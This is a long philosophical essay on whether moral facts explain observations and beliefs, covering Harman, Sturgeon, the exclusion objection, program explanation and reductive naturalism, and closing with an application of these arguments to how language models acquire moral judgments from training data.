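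Thomson supports her view with a case in which a moral property of a cause plainly has nothing to do with the effect, and concludes that Sturgeon's examples closely resemble it. Sturgeon replies in the Dreier collection that nobody would be tempted to offer a moral explanation in Thomson's case, whereas many people do say that injustice caused a rebellion or that decency kept someone from doing something. This is some evidence that the cases differ, but not strong evidence, because Thomson thinks that people who say such things are mistaken or are really referring to the underlying natural properties.

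Nick Zangwill, whose chapter follows Sturgeon's in the same collection, also doubts whether the counterfactuals are true. Sturgeon had called it implausible that "we would all have believed" Hitler was depraved even if he hadn't been. Zangwill asks who "we" are, and whether they include pre-war Germans. Whether people's judgments follow the moral facts depends on the moral beliefs they start with. Sturgeon can accept this, since he claims only that reasonably sensitive people's judgments often vary with the facts. But the dependence then has to be established for each group rather than assumed for everyone. Zangwill adds that even a true counterfactual need not indicate a causal connection.

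Zangwill accepts some moral explanations. He agrees that people died because Woodworth was no good and that Hitler's depravity helps explain what he did. He denies only that moral facts ever explain people's beliefs about them, so he rejects the claim that Woodworth's being no good explains why DeVoto thought so.

Sturgeon finds this combination odd. If Hitler's depravity could change the course of world history, it should have been able to cause something as small as one person's belief that he was depraved. Moral facts also seem able to produce false beliefs. Sturgeon borrows an example from Warren Quinn, in which a rather bad man strikes us as fairly decent because we always see him among worse villains. It would be surprising if moral facts could produce false beliefs but never true ones.

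Sturgeon adds a case from outside ethics. According to the historian Joseph Horowitz, Arturo Toscanini was a great conductor, and much of the American public from the 1920s to the 1940s believed he was, but his greatness did not explain their belief. Horowitz attributes the belief to the promotional skill of David Sarnoff, the president of the record company RCA, along with a culturally insecure audience's wish for an Old World idol and Toscanini's well-publicised opposition to fascism. Horowitz needed a great deal of historical evidence to argue this. If Zangwill were right about all evaluative beliefs, Horowitz could have reached his main conclusion without that evidence.

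This suggests a better use for the idea of dependence. People use evidence to distinguish admirers who responded to a conductor's merit from those who responded to publicity. They ask, for instance, whether the admirers would have cheered a mediocre conductor with the same publicity. This test can show that a belief had nothing to do with merit, which philosophical argument alone could not show. The answer still leaves open whether the merit itself had an effect or only the features that made the performances good.

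### Harman's demand for an account

Harman answered Sturgeon in "Moral Explanations of Natural Facts" (1986), where Jane is the observer and Albert is the person burning the cat. As Field (2010) reports in a thesis on the debate, Harman denies that true counterfactuals are enough. He asks for "some account of how the actual wrongness" of Albert's act could help explain Jane's disapproval, and the account must be believable. If the wrongness affected the quality of the light reaching Jane's eyes, it would be as testable as anything in physics, but nobody believes that it does.

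Harman supports the demand by raising the possibility of moral epiphenomenalism, the view that moral properties are real and depend on natural ones but have no effects of their own. An epiphenomenalist can accept every one of Sturgeon's counterfactuals. If Albert's act had not been wrong, it would have been a different act, and Jane would have reacted differently. So we cannot use the counterfactuals to choose between Sturgeon's view and epiphenomenalism.

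A reductive naturalist could say that wrongness affects Jane in whatever way the natural property identical to it does, and Harman would accept that answer. Sturgeon can't give it because he is a non-reductive naturalist.

Sturgeon replied the same year in *Harman on moral explanations of natural facts* (1986). According to Field, he agrees that an epiphenomenalist can accept the counterfactuals, but says we need some independent reason to believe epiphenomenalism. The mere possibility that it is true should not make us give up explanations that otherwise seem good. Sturgeon argues that if we rejected moral explanations just because the base facts could do all the explaining, we would have to reject psychological and biological explanations too.

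Field also reports Alexander Miller's objection to this answer. Sturgeon had offered counterfactual dependence as sufficient for explanatory relevance. If a moral property could pass the test while explaining nothing, dependence is not sufficient, whether or not anyone has a reason to believe epiphenomenalism. Miller is right about that, but Sturgeon can rely on a weaker claim, that dependence is good evidence of relevance unless there is some reason to think otherwise. People usually treat dependence this way. If a rash appears when someone takes a drug and disappears when she stops, a doctor will suspect the drug, even knowing that such patterns can mislead.

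In the Dreier collection, Sturgeon comes closer to the account Harman wanted. He says that moral facts don't produce beliefs "by reaching out and grabbing our minds in some ghostly way", but work through the moral outlook people already have. Jane sees what Albert is doing, her outlook leads her to notice the cruelty and count it as wrong, and she judges that it is wrong. Harman could accept every step and still ask what role the wrongness plays in the explanation. Sturgeon would say that it plays the same role as the cruelty, because in this case the wrongness consists in the cruelty.

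On this account, Jane can recognise wrongness only because her moral outlook is roughly correct, so Sturgeon thinks it fair to ask how she came to have such an outlook. Appealing to her earlier moral observations doesn't help, since she would have needed such an outlook to make them. Sturgeon answers that people start with many moral views from various sources, and correct them against one another and against what they learn about the world. John Rawls called the goal of this process reflective equilibrium. If the starting views are close enough to the truth, and in the right ways, the corrections will bring people closer, until their method is reliable enough to give them knowledge.

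Sturgeon thinks that physicists are in the same position, since they also need a roughly correct theory before their observations can teach them much about protons. The comparison is fair, but if people's starting moral views were far from the truth, they could make their beliefs more and more consistent without making them more accurate. Sturgeon believes there is good reason to think our methods are reliable in both subjects, but he leaves that argument for another occasion.

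### How much Sturgeon has to show

Part of the remaining disagreement is about the standard a moral explanation has to meet. Harman asks whether we need moral facts to explain anything. Sturgeon thinks the better question is whether it is reasonable to believe moral explanations, since two explanations of the same event can both be true. A historian can believe that a revolt began because of police beatings and also that it began because the government was unjust, without first deciding which explanation is better.

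Sturgeon's reply largely succeeds by his own standard, because Harman has not given anyone who trusts ordinary moral beliefs a good reason to stop saying that Woodworth's bad character led to deaths. Whether it succeeds by Harman's standard is still open. The counterfactual test can't show that an explanation is better for including moral facts, and the account of how wrongness affects Jane works only if wrongness is related to cruelty in the way Sturgeon thinks. Sturgeon himself concedes that we might reasonably be suspicious of moral explanations if they "never had distinctive insight to contribute".

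## Whether moral properties explain anything beyond the natural facts beneath them

Suppose a government seizes farmland, clears the streets at night and sends soldiers to club bystanders, and the people revolt. Someone who says they revolted because the government was unjust may be evaluating these events without adding to the explanation. If the underlying natural facts always explain whatever a moral fact seems to explain, then moral explanations add nothing distinctive. Philosophers call this the exclusion objection.

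### The exclusion objection

Jaegwon Kim devised the best-known form of the argument for the philosophy of mind. He used it against the view that mental states cause behaviour without being identical to brain states. Zhong (2010), in *A Non-Reductive Naturalist Approach to Moral Explanation*, considers how a critic could apply it to morality. In a simplified form, it runs:

1. Whenever a moral fact seems to cause something, the base facts are enough to cause it.
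2. The moral fact is not identical to the base facts.
3. Events do not regularly have two separate causes, each sufficient by itself.
4. So the moral fact does not cause anything.

It would be absurd to suppose that every judgment of wrongness has two causes, each sufficient on its own, as a tiger's death does when two hunters fire fatal shots at the same moment.

The conclusion is the moral epiphenomenalism that Harman raised against Sturgeon. It isn't quite enough for Harman's purpose, because he allows that mathematics helps explain observations without causing any. A critic must also argue that moral facts add nothing to explanations in a non-causal way. Brenner, in *Theism and Explanationist Defenses of Moral Realism*, finds such an argument in Harman's remarks about simplicity. If seizures and beatings explain the revolt, an explanation that also mentions injustice is more complicated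 but explains nothing more.

In Thomson's version, Donald does something rude and a tape recorder picks up the sound. His rudeness plainly doesn't explain why the sound is on the tape. According to Cline, Thomson thinks rudeness explains nothing else either, because the features that make behaviour rude do all the explaining. But the recorder would have picked up a polite sound of the same volume, whereas a person who took offence at Donald would probably not have minded one. Thomson therefore needs a further argument to show that Donald's rudeness doesn't explain the person's offence.

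In *Moral Facts and Best Explanations*, Leiter (2001) argues that Geoffrey Sayre-McCord's moral explanation, that honesty engenders trust, is no better than the claim that people trust those they perceive as honest, since a swindler can win trust and an honest person with a shifty manner may not. Leiter adds that Americans trusted their leaders during the Persian Gulf War despite Vietnam and Watergate, so honesty can't be the general explanation of trust. Simon Blackburn, a quasi-realist, similarly prefers to explain protests by people's attitudes to their society.

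These arguments replace the moral fact with something it may have caused, rather than with the natural facts beneath it. For example, people often perceive someone as honest because she is honest. Sinclair (2011), in *The Explanationist Argument For Moral Realism*, adds that injustice may provoke violence even among people who have no concept of justice. Such people can't be reacting to a belief that their society is unjust, though they presumably notice natural facts that make it unjust, such as beatings.

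Robert Audi does appeal to base facts, and the revolt described above is his example. He argues that we recognise injustice only by noticing things like land seizures, and that these are enough to explain the revolt. Zhong answers that we also recognise other people's thoughts only from what they say and do, yet Audi accepts that thoughts have effects. Zhong also suspects that descriptions such as "arbitrary curfews" and "police brutality" are already partly moral. Audi anticipated this complaint by describing only the soldiers' movements, but that description may omit something the explanation needs, since soldiers who clear the streets at night during an epidemic might not provoke a revolt.

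### How far the comparison with beliefs and genes holds

Sturgeon replied to Harman that the same reasoning would eliminate psychological and biological explanations too, and this reply also applies to the exclusion argument. A woman goes to the fridge because she believes there is milk in it, and her belief depends on the state of her brain. Genes depend on molecules in the same way, and a rise in interest rates consists of what many bankers and borrowers do. If base facts always made higher-level facts redundant, only fundamental physics would explain anything. Few critics of moral explanation want to accept that. Cline notes that Thomson, for one, doesn't seem to want to give up psychological states.

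This is a good reply to anyone who relies on exclusion as a general principle. But it doesn't show that wrongness is like belief in the relevant respects, and David Zimmerman has argued that it isn't. We can describe what pain does without mentioning the brain. Injury causes it, and it makes animals wince and protect the injured part. This is what all pains have in common, however different their physical bases. Zimmerman doubts that anyone can similarly describe what all wrong acts have in common.

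In *Moral Reality Revisited*, the legal philosopher Michael Moore (1992) replies that moral properties have typical effects too, including a tendency to cause moral beliefs. He admits that this can't be their only effect, or "wrongness" would just be a name for whatever makes people believe things are wrong, and citing it wouldn't explain those beliefs. So he adds effects on behaviour, such as the unrest that Peter Railton suggests unjust societies tend to suffer even when their members believe them to be just.

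Whether moral properties have such effects is partly an empirical question, and here the comparison with psychology is weaker. Psychologists use beliefs and desires to predict behaviour that nobody can yet predict from neurons. Leiter says that serious empirical researchers have ignored moral explanations. He finds one possible exception among historians, Thomas Haskell's account of the end of slavery, but thinks even Haskell may need only the fact that people believed slavery was wrong. He says the standard histories explain the end of segregation in the United States by black migration to northern cities, the frustrations of black veterans and the need to win support in Africa and Asia during the Cold War.

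But Leiter's survey doesn't settle the matter. As Sturgeon points out, biographers constantly explain people's actions by their moral character. Joshua Cohen has argued that the injustice of slavery, and not just people's belief that it was unjust, helped end it. And the three factors in Leiter's account of segregation could have mattered partly because segregation was unjust. For example, the veterans were frustrated by obstacles to benefits they had earned.

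### What a higher-level property could add

A property might earn a place in an explanation by unifying cases that have no lower-level description in common. Zhong imagines that dogs, bats and humans in pain are all in different physical states, but that all of them tend to wince. An explanation in terms of the dog's physical state would not apply to the bat, whereas an explanation in terms of pain applies to both. The same is true, Zhong suggests, of these two arguments about revolts:

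- Unjust societies tend to have revolts. This society is unjust. So it tends to have revolts.
- Societies without political rights tend to have revolts. This society has no political rights. So it tends to have revolts.

Only the argument about injustice also covers a society whose people revolt over racial discrimination. We could cover the same cases by listing every form of injustice, but we would still want to know why such different things all lead to revolt. Sayre-McCord thinks that moral concepts identify similarities that are "uncapturable with finer-grained or differently structured categories".

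This defence succeeds only if unjust societies tend to revolt. Zhong assumes this for the sake of the example, but slavery and caste systems have lasted for centuries. The defence also requires that no non-moral description unify the cases equally well. A sociologist might say that these societies all deny many people's interests, and Leiter thinks we can define interests without moral terms, as what people would want under suitable conditions. Zhong compares injustice only with particular forms of injustice and with a list of them, so the comparison does not rule out this description.

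Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit (1990) describe how a higher-level property can help explain an event without causing it. Suppose hot water cracks its glass container. A process explanation identifies the molecules whose momentum broke the glass. A program explanation cites the water's temperature, which ensured that some molecules would hit the glass hard enough. Only the program explanation conveys that if those molecules had been elsewhere, others would have cracked the glass.

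Sinclair shows how David Brink's example of South Africa under apartheid could be a program explanation. Racial oppression there consisted of particular legal, economic and social restrictions. Brink points out that slightly different restrictions would also have led to protest, and that the only thing these possible sets of restrictions share is that they would have been oppressive. Someone who cites only the actual restrictions therefore leaves out that the protests did not depend on their details.

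Alexander Miller developed this defence on the realists' behalf and then rejected it. He argues that we value program explanations only because our knowledge is limited. On his view, someone who knew everything about the molecules would not need to mention temperature, and what exists shouldn't depend on what people with limited knowledge find useful. Mark Nelson and Paul Bloomfield have defended program explanation against him. Field (2010) sides with Miller in *Can Program Explanation Confer Ontological Rights for the Cornell Realist Variety*, arguing that someone who knew all the lower-level facts would already know why the relevant counterfactuals were true.

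Miller's standard seems too demanding, because beliefs and genes might fail it too. Sinclair also doubts that beings as limited as we are could infer much from it. He suggests the weaker conclusion that a property's place in a good explanation gives us some reason to believe in it. That would be enough to answer Harman, who asked whether people have evidence for moral claims, not what an all-knowing observer would believe.

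Sinclair himself objects that explanations consist of words, so Brink's example shows only that a word such as "injustice" belongs in a good explanation. An expressivist can accept this. People may apply the word to many different sets of restrictions because they disapprove of them all. The word could then be useful without naming a property that the restrictions share. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to prove moral realism from the fact that people give moral explanations. It matters less to a realist who only wants to answer Harman, because Sinclair allows that realist to assume that moral words refer to properties.

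Stephen Yablo's idea of proportionality gives higher-level properties a stronger role, as causes. On this view, a cause should include what the effect depended on and leave out what made no difference. Suppose a driver stops at a scarlet traffic light. If the light had not been scarlet, it would probably have been another shade of red, and she would still have stopped. If it had not been red, she would have driven on. So the best candidate for the cause is the light's being red, rather than its exact shade.

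If Yablo is right, the lower-level property is sometimes the one an explanation can do without. Zhong applies this idea to Sam, who helps people at considerable personal sacrifice because he is compassionate. Sam's compassion consists of a particular set of psychological traits, but he would still have helped if slightly different traits had made him compassionate.

Proportionality helps less in the case of the burning cat. The passer-by would also have objected if the children had used lighter fluid instead of gasoline, or had drowned the cat instead of burning it, so these details aren't needed to explain her reaction. But it doesn't follow that the act's wrongness explains it. Drivers stop for every shade of red, but she would not react to every kind of wrong act, such as a well-hidden fraud. Her reaction seems to depend on seeing the kind of act she condemns, and such acts are mostly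 wrong only if her moral outlook is accurate.

Zhong also considers the view that a cause is something that makes its effect more probable, using calculations from Kim. We can apply Kim's numbers to an invented group of societies, 30% of which are unjust. In 60% of the unjust societies, the injustice consists of land seizures, and the chance of revolt is 0.8. In the other 40% it consists of censorship, and the chance is 0.3. In just societies the chance is 0.4. Then:

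P(revolt | unjust) = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6

P(revolt | just) = 0.4

Injustice makes revolt more likely, but censorship makes it less likely. The chance of revolt is 0.3 in societies with censorship and about 0.48 in all the others together. Zhong concludes that a moral property can be a better candidate for the cause than the property it consists of. But someone who knows that a society's injustice consists of censorship should put the chance of revolt at 0.3, and the fact that the society is unjust gives her no reason to change that estimate. The moral property is useful to people who don't know the underlying facts, which is close to what Miller said about program explanations.

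James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) gives an interventionist account of causation, on which causal claims are about what would happen in an ideal experiment. Roughly, X causes Y if some possible change to X would change Y while everything that could affect Y by another route stays the same. The base facts of the burning could affect the passer-by through another route, so we would have to hold them fixed and change only whether the burning was wrong, but supervenience makes that change impossible.

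Such a strict rule would also stop us from saying that beliefs cause actions, because beliefs depend on physical facts. Woodward later argued that we should not hold a property's base fixed when we test that property. If we relax the rule in this way, beliefs pass the test again. Wrongness also passes, but so would an idle property that depended on the same base facts. Sturgeon's counterfactual test had the same problem.

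Program explanation is the best of these four answers to Harman because it shows how a moral property could add information without being a further cause. Realists still need to find cases in which only a moral property would provide that information.

### Cruelty, oppression and wrongness

Many of the most convincing moral explanations use words such as "cruel", "honest" and "oppressive". Philosophers call these thick terms, because they describe something and also seem to evaluate it. Thin terms such as "good" and "wrong" evaluate something without describing it much. Cline argues that explanations with thick terms are often good but may not count as moral explanations, while those with thin terms do count but are usually poor.

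The first half of his argument relies on Pekka Väyrynen's view (2013) that thick terms are purely descriptive, and that listeners infer the evaluation from attitudes they share with the speaker. For example, one person says Madonna's stage show is lewd, and another says it isn't, because the performers keep their private parts covered. The second speaker isn't denying that lewd shows are bad. A third person could say, without misusing the word, that the show is no worse for its sexual content, lewd or not. Similarly, "He feeds his kids GMOs every day" can be a criticism among people who distrust genetically modified food, although "GMO" only describes the food.

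If Väyrynen is right, such explanations don't depend on any evaluation. If the singer Jim Morrison's lewd behaviour at a 1969 Miami concert led to his arrest, that is true whether or not lewdness is bad. Similarly, even if oppression caused the protests in South Africa and we can't reduce oppression to physics, it doesn't follow that an irreducible moral property caused them. Cline says we could turn this into a moral explanation by identifying badness with some descriptive property, but that would be reductive naturalism, which Cornell realists reject.

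Cornell realists could rely on thin terms such as "good" instead, but Cline thinks these explain very little. "Mother Teresa's selfless charity won her a Nobel Prize" is much more informative than "Mother Teresa's goodness won her a Nobel Prize", since the committee ignores most ways of being good. Similarly, Woodworth's cowardice and selfishness explain the failed rescue better than his being no good, which could mean that he robbed banks or was just rude in public. In psychology, by contrast, people accept higher-level explanations because they are more informative than explanations in terms of neurons.

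Cline acknowledges that Väyrynen's view is controversial, but realists can also reply without rejecting it. A word's meaning doesn't settle what kind of property it refers to. Even if "cruel" doesn't mean "bad in a certain way", cruelty could still be a moral property, because an act's cruelty might always count against it. Realists would then have to explain what makes a property moral, if not the words we use for it.

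Michael Moore defends explanations that use "wrong" itself. The children voluntarily made a cat suffer, without saving anyone's life or sparing other animals. Many other harms would also have led us to judge their act wrong, and many benefits would have led us to judge it permissible. Moore concludes that no description of the underlying natural facts explains our judgment as well as the act's wrongness does.

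Moore's argument works better for a pattern of judgments than for a single one. "They were burning a cat for fun" explains a passer-by's reaction more fully than "They were doing something wrong". But "wrong" seems to explain more when we ask why she condemns so many different acts. A critic can instead attribute this pattern to her concept of wrongness. Moore replies that people also judge new situations that their existing concept doesn't cover, and that it would be odd for people to have the concept if wrong acts had nothing in common. These are reasonable points, though sympathy with victims might explain both the new judgments and the concept.

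Cline considers a harder case, in which Joan is well adjusted because she had good parents. This explanation is informative, and "good parents" is evaluative. He replies that "good" here means something like meeting the standards for a parent, just as a good assassin is stealthy and reliable without being a good person. Someone might also say that good people tend to flourish, which is more general than any claim about a particular virtue. Cline thinks a reductionist can accommodate this too, by saying that good people flourish because they do what they would advise themselves to do if they reasoned ideally.

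### What reduction solves and what it costs

Reductive naturalists reject the second premise of the exclusion argument, so they can tell Harman, as Sturgeon could not, that wrongness affects observers because it is identical to a natural property that affects them. As Zhong points out, this answer works on any theory of explanation, so reductionists don't have to choose among unification, program explanation and the others.

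Harman answered his own challenge with a reduction of this kind. Sinclair notes that Harman had argued in 1975 that moral facts reduce to facts about agents' motives. Michael Moore instead identifies wrongness with a long disjunction of natural properties, each sufficient to make an act wrong. On his view, the needless suffering that the children voluntarily caused the cat was the wrongness of their act, so if the suffering caused our belief, the wrongness did too. Moore borrows an example from Kim to show that a disjunctive property can be a single property. Being less than one metre long is equivalent to an infinite disjunction of more specific properties, but nobody doubts that it is one property. The example only partly supports Moore, because we understand "less than one metre" without listing those properties, whereas philosophers disagree about what belongs on the list for wrongness.

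A reductionist also has to justify identifying moral properties with natural ones. Railton imagines a "puckish naturalist" who declares that goodness is the property of being full of cholesterol, and then says that goodness explains heart disease. Being full of cholesterol does explain heart disease, but that is no evidence that this property is goodness. Leiter argues that anyone who reduces one class of things to a completely different one needs a substantial theory to support the reduction. Since the theory makes our picture of the world more complicated, it should also explain something we couldn't explain before.

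Railton's proposal is the most detailed attempt to meet this demand. He identifies what is morally best with what is instrumentally rational from a social point of view, roughly what would best serve everyone's interests taken together. When a society ignores some people's interests, those people tend to form common values and press for change. Departures from social rationality can therefore explain unrest and, over long periods, changes in moral norms. Leiter replies that even if this is good social science, Railton needs an independent argument that "morally right" refers to social rationality. Kantians would deny that it does, and Leiter expects the definition to fail because moral opinions vary.

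Warren Quinn raises a related problem about evidence. Before anyone knew that heat was molecular motion, people could detect heat by how it felt, so scientists could compare the heat people felt with the motion of molecules. Quinn doubts that moral badness has any comparable feel. Michael Moore replies that we can discover a property in many ways. Martians who had never felt pain could learn about it by studying human behaviour, and we might discover moral properties by their effects. But this brings back the question of whether moral properties have distinctive effects.

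A further problem concerns reasons for action. An act's wrongness seems to give people a reason not to do it, and it is hard to see how a purely natural fact could do that by itself. Moore accepts that wrongness need not motivate anybody and that the prescriptive force of "wrong" is not part of its meaning. Many philosophers would say such a property is not what they meant by wrongness. Harman's reduction avoids this problem by connecting moral facts to agents' own aims, but then whether the children ought to leave the cat alone may depend on what the children care about.

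Zhong complains that reduction preserves the reality of morality but not its autonomy, because moral facts are then only psychological, biological or social facts. A reductionist may not see this as a loss. Rival reductions raise a more practical difficulty, because they can explain the same judgment equally well. One reductionist might say that wrongness is the frustration of preferences, and another that it is the infliction of needless suffering. Burning the cat does both, so each can say that its wrongness explains the passer-by's reaction. They could test which property people respond to by looking at whether people condemn acts that frustrate preferences without causing suffering, but they would still have to argue that this property is wrongness.

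## What it means to explain a model's moral judgments by its training

Nobody can list everything that shaped the passer-by's moral outlook. A language model's developers can come much closer to listing what shaped the model's, since they have the training text, the raters' preferences and the program that adjusted the weights. When the model condemns burning the cat, they seem able to explain why without asking whether burning cats is wrong. Harman's argument therefore looks stronger for models than for people.

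No published work seems to raise Harman's challenge by name for language models, so what follows applies the original arguments to them directly. Klincewicz and Frank (2018), in *Making Metaethics Work for AI*, come close. They suggest that if naturalist realism is true, an AI that gives moral advice would work "like a moral microscope", revealing facts that people can't detect unaided. If anti-realism is true, it would be more like an automated food critic, with sophisticated opinions on matters of taste. Their main concern is the risk of bad advice, but the microscope comparison also raises Harman's question, because we learn about a specimen from a microscope only because the specimen helps produce the image.

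### Three things to explain

Someone who asks why a model makes the moral judgments it does may want an explanation of a single verdict, of a moral representation inside the model, or of the general pattern of its verdicts. Moral facts would have to play a different role in each explanation.

A single verdict is the model's answer to one prompt, such as "wrong" in reply to the description of the cat. It results from the prompt, the weights and, if the software picks tokens at random, chance. The user has usually made up the scene, so there is no act whose wrongness could have had any effect. The doctor and patients in Harman's Room 306 case were also imaginary. At most, the wrongness of real past acts helped to shape the weights.

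A moral representation is a lasting feature of the network, and we can ask why training produced it. Suppose a passage describes what a man did to his dog and continues, "When the neighbours found out, they were". A network that distinguishes cruelty from kindness can give "horrified" a high probability if the man was cruel and a low one if he was kind, which reduces its penalty. Training therefore favours this distinction even though nobody specified it. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work suggesting that large-scale training on text can produce moral abstractions without explicit moral supervision.

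A model might condemn arson, fraud and betrayal but allow surgery and self-defence, and extend these judgments to cases that nobody has written about. To explain this pattern, we may need to know what the condemned acts have in common, which we don't need to know to explain any single verdict. Michael Moore's defence of "wrong" as an explanation of people's judgments was also most plausible for patterns of judgments.

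An explanation of one of these may not explain the others. A model that usually distinguishes cruelty from kindness might still have condemned the children in this case only because the prompt contained the word "gasoline".

### From acts to outputs

The main causal chain that leads to a model's verdict is:

acts → people's reactions → writing → training text → weights → output

The prompt enters the causal chain just before the output. Raters' reactions affect the weights more directly than writers' reactions do, through the feedback that developers collect. Much is lost along the chain because most acts go unrecorded and developers filter the text they collect. Some writers, such as novelists, also react to imaginary acts. Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, point out that new models are increasingly trained on text written by other models. Some of what a new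 model learns about "wrong" therefore comes from moral judgments in text that older models wrote.

Moral facts could enter this chain in two places. The wrongness of an act might help explain why people reacted as they did, which is what Sturgeon says about the cat. Or a moral fact might help explain the act itself, as Hitler's depravity does on Sturgeon's account. If Sturgeon is right, Hitler's depravity helped cause the crimes that historians wrote about, and so helped cause a language model to call him depraved.

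Harman couldn't dismiss this just because the chain is long. In *Ethics and observation*, he counts a physical theory as helping to explain an observation even though the proton, the trail and the light come between the two.

### The argument from screening off

The best argument that moral facts don't help explain a model's moral judgments relies on what philosophers call screening off. A nearer cause screens off a more distant one if, once we know the nearer cause, knowing the distant one doesn't improve our predictions. For example, if both parents carry the gene variant for cystic fibrosis, each of their children has a one-in-four chance of having the disease. Learning which grandparents carried the variant doesn't change that figure.

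Let R be the model's moral representation, D the training data (including the raters' preferences), O the objective and the rest of the training procedure, and M the moral facts about the acts that people wrote about. Then:

P(R | D, O, M) = P(R | D, O)

In words, once we know the data and the objective, the moral facts don't change the probability that the model will have the representation. This is true because the training program reads files and does arithmetic, and has no other contact with the acts in question. If we also fix the random starting weights and the order of the passages, the result is determined, apart from small differences in hardware rounding.

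A critic can now argue as follows:

1. The data and the objective screen off the moral facts.
2. If some facts screen off another fact, that other fact adds nothing to the explanation.
3. So moral facts are explanatorily idle.

The same reasoning applies to the pattern of verdicts and, once we include the prompt, to a single verdict.

The equation is informative only if M stands for a particular moral fact, such as that a certain master treated his slaves unjustly. Basic moral principles, if true, are probably necessarily true and so have a probability of 1. Learning something with a probability of 1 never changes the probability of anything else, so the equation would hold for such a principle whatever R was, just as it would for 5 + 7 = 12. Harman allows that mathematics helps explain observations, so he couldn't use this result to show that moral principles don't.

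### Why the same equation holds for protons

Language models also represent protons. They can say what a proton's charge is, distinguish protons from electrons and predict which way a proton will curve in a magnetic field. Let R* be a model's representation of protons, and X the facts about protons that physicists have discovered. Then:

P(R* | D, O, X) = P(R* | D, O)

Training text describes protons as it does largely because physicists detected them, so protons help explain why models represent protons. But as before, once we know what the text contains, information about the protons in physicists' laboratories doesn't further help us predict what the model will learn. The critic's second premise would therefore wrongly imply that protons have nothing to do with why models represent them.

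So the second premise is false. The grandparents' genes help explain the child's cystic fibrosis because they explain the parents' genes, even though the parents' genes screen them off. The critic's premise would also rule out explaining a model's verdicts by its training, because the weights screen off the training. Once we know the weights and the prompt, knowing what text the model learned from doesn't help us predict its output.

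A calculation with invented numbers shows how a remote fact can matter even though nearer facts screen it off. Suppose that if a volcano erupted in some ancient year, there is a 0.9 chance that surviving texts record the eruption. If it didn't erupt, there is a 0.2 chance that they record one anyway, because of a legend. A model that learns from texts recording the eruption has a 0.95 chance of reporting it, and a model that learns from other texts has a 0.05 chance. Then:

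P(report | eruption) = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86

P(report | no eruption) = 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.23

For anyone who already knows what the texts contain, the eruption makes no further difference to the prediction. For anyone who doesn't, it raises the probability from 0.23 to 0.86. In general, with the training procedure held fixed and *d* standing for each possible body of training data:

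P(R | M) = the sum, over every *d*, of P(R | *d*) × P(*d* | M)

M appears only in the last term, so moral facts can help explain what a model learns only by helping to explain why the training data has the patterns it has. The critic could try screening off again here, because the base facts of the acts people wrote about fix which of them were wrong. But this is the exclusion objection again, and it would also count against explanations that cite protons, since facts about quarks fix the facts about protons in much the same way.

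### "Proton", "witch" and "wrong"

The next question is whether moral facts help explain why people write what they do. To approach it, we can compare "wrong" with two words whose status is clear. One is "witch," which here means someone who harms others by magic, as it did in the European witch trials.

| Word | A pattern in the text | What best explains it | Is the thing named part of the explanation? |
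|---|---|---|---|
| "proton" | Laboratories with different instruments report the same mass and charge | Physicists detected protons and measured them | Yes |
| "witch" | Accusations follow quarrels and misfortunes, and confessions resemble one another | Fear, torture, leading questions and manuals describing what witches do | No |
| "wrong" | Writers in many places condemn cruelty, theft and betrayal | Reactions to harm and broken trust, together with upbringing and shared interests | Disputed |

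A moral representation in a language model isn't by itself evidence of moral facts, however clear it is and however much the model uses it. A model can also learn the word "witch" well enough to describe a witch's pact with the devil, explain how a seventeenth-century judge would have recognised a witch, and continue a trial record convincingly. If researchers found a clear direction for witches in its activations, nobody would take this as evidence that witches existed.

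Realists and their critics can agree on many of the causes of what people write about wrongness. People condemn cruelty partly because victims suffer, onlookers sympathise with them and parents teach their children to condemn it. They disagree about whether wrongness itself is also a cause. A reductive naturalist who identifies wrongness with needless suffering will say it obviously is. Error theorists will say that "wrong" is like "witch", a word people have applied to things although nothing fits it. In the chapter after *Ethics and observation*, Harman notes that some extreme nihilists have called morality a superstitious remnant of religion. Many non-naturalists would reject both views, since they think that acts really are wrong but that their wrongness has no effect on what anyone writes.

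The comparison with witches fails in one important respect. Historians can explain the witch trials without supposing that anyone had any of the powers thought to make someone a witch, such as the power to kill a cow by cursing it. But the best explanation of why people condemn cruelty includes the victims' pain and the tormentors' motives, which many realists think are what the wrongness of cruelty consists in. An error theorist has to deny that these facts amount to wrongness, and needs an argument for this beyond the explanation of the text.

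But "wrong" isn't much like "proton" either. Physicists using quite different methods have found that a proton's mass is about 1,836 times an electron's, and a physicist who expected another figure would have had to give it up. People who disagree about whether an act is wrong have no comparable measurement to make. Realists can point to changes in moral opinion instead. A paper with the same title as Sturgeon's, *Moral Explanations*, discusses Martin Luther King's remark that the arc of the moral universe "bends towards justice". On one reading, the remark means that societies tend to develop more just institutions because those institutions are just. If that is correct, justice helps explain why older books often defend slavery and newer ones almost never do. But a critic can explain the same change by the spread of sympathy, or by who was able to publish.

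Pock and colleagues offer a different account of what models learn. They treat values such as fairness as "social objects", which exist through how people in a society think, speak and act. A child learns what fairness is from the norms around her, and her own words and actions slightly change those norms. Since models learn from the same society's language, Pock and colleagues conclude that even a model with no special training in values grasps morality "in concept". On this view, "wrong" might be like "money", which names something real that depends on how people treat it. Moral facts of that kind could easily help explain what people write. They might also suit Harman, who came to accept moral facts that depend on people's aims.

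This account of how the word "wrong" gets its place in the text applies equally well to "witch". "Witch" was a social category too, and people could be killed for being put in it. Pock and colleagues say that their theory of meaning avoids the question of "real" referents entirely, so that "Hamlet" needs no referent beyond the experiences it calls up. The theory therefore can't settle whether "wrong" refers to something real, as "proton" does, or fails to, as "witch" does.

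In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar asks why models learn good moral reasoning from text that also contains so much bad reasoning. A realist might answer that good moral reasoning responds to something real and so forms a more consistent pattern than errors, which vary from writer to writer. Training could then pick out the consistent part, as it presumably does when a model learns astronomy from text that also contains astrology. But later training may have suppressed the bad reasoning, and people may call a model's reasoning good because it resembles their own. Errors that most writers shared would also form a consistent pattern, as they did in centuries of writing about slavery.

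### Changing the described act

Sturgeon's counterfactual test is easy to run on a single model verdict. We give the model a description of children pouring gasoline on a cat and setting it alight, and record the probability it assigns to "wrong". We then change the description so that the children wash the cat with warm water. If the probability falls from, say, 0.98 to 0.03, the verdict depends on the act described. We can rerun the same weights on both descriptions as often as we like, whereas we can only estimate what a human observer would have thought if the children had acted differently.

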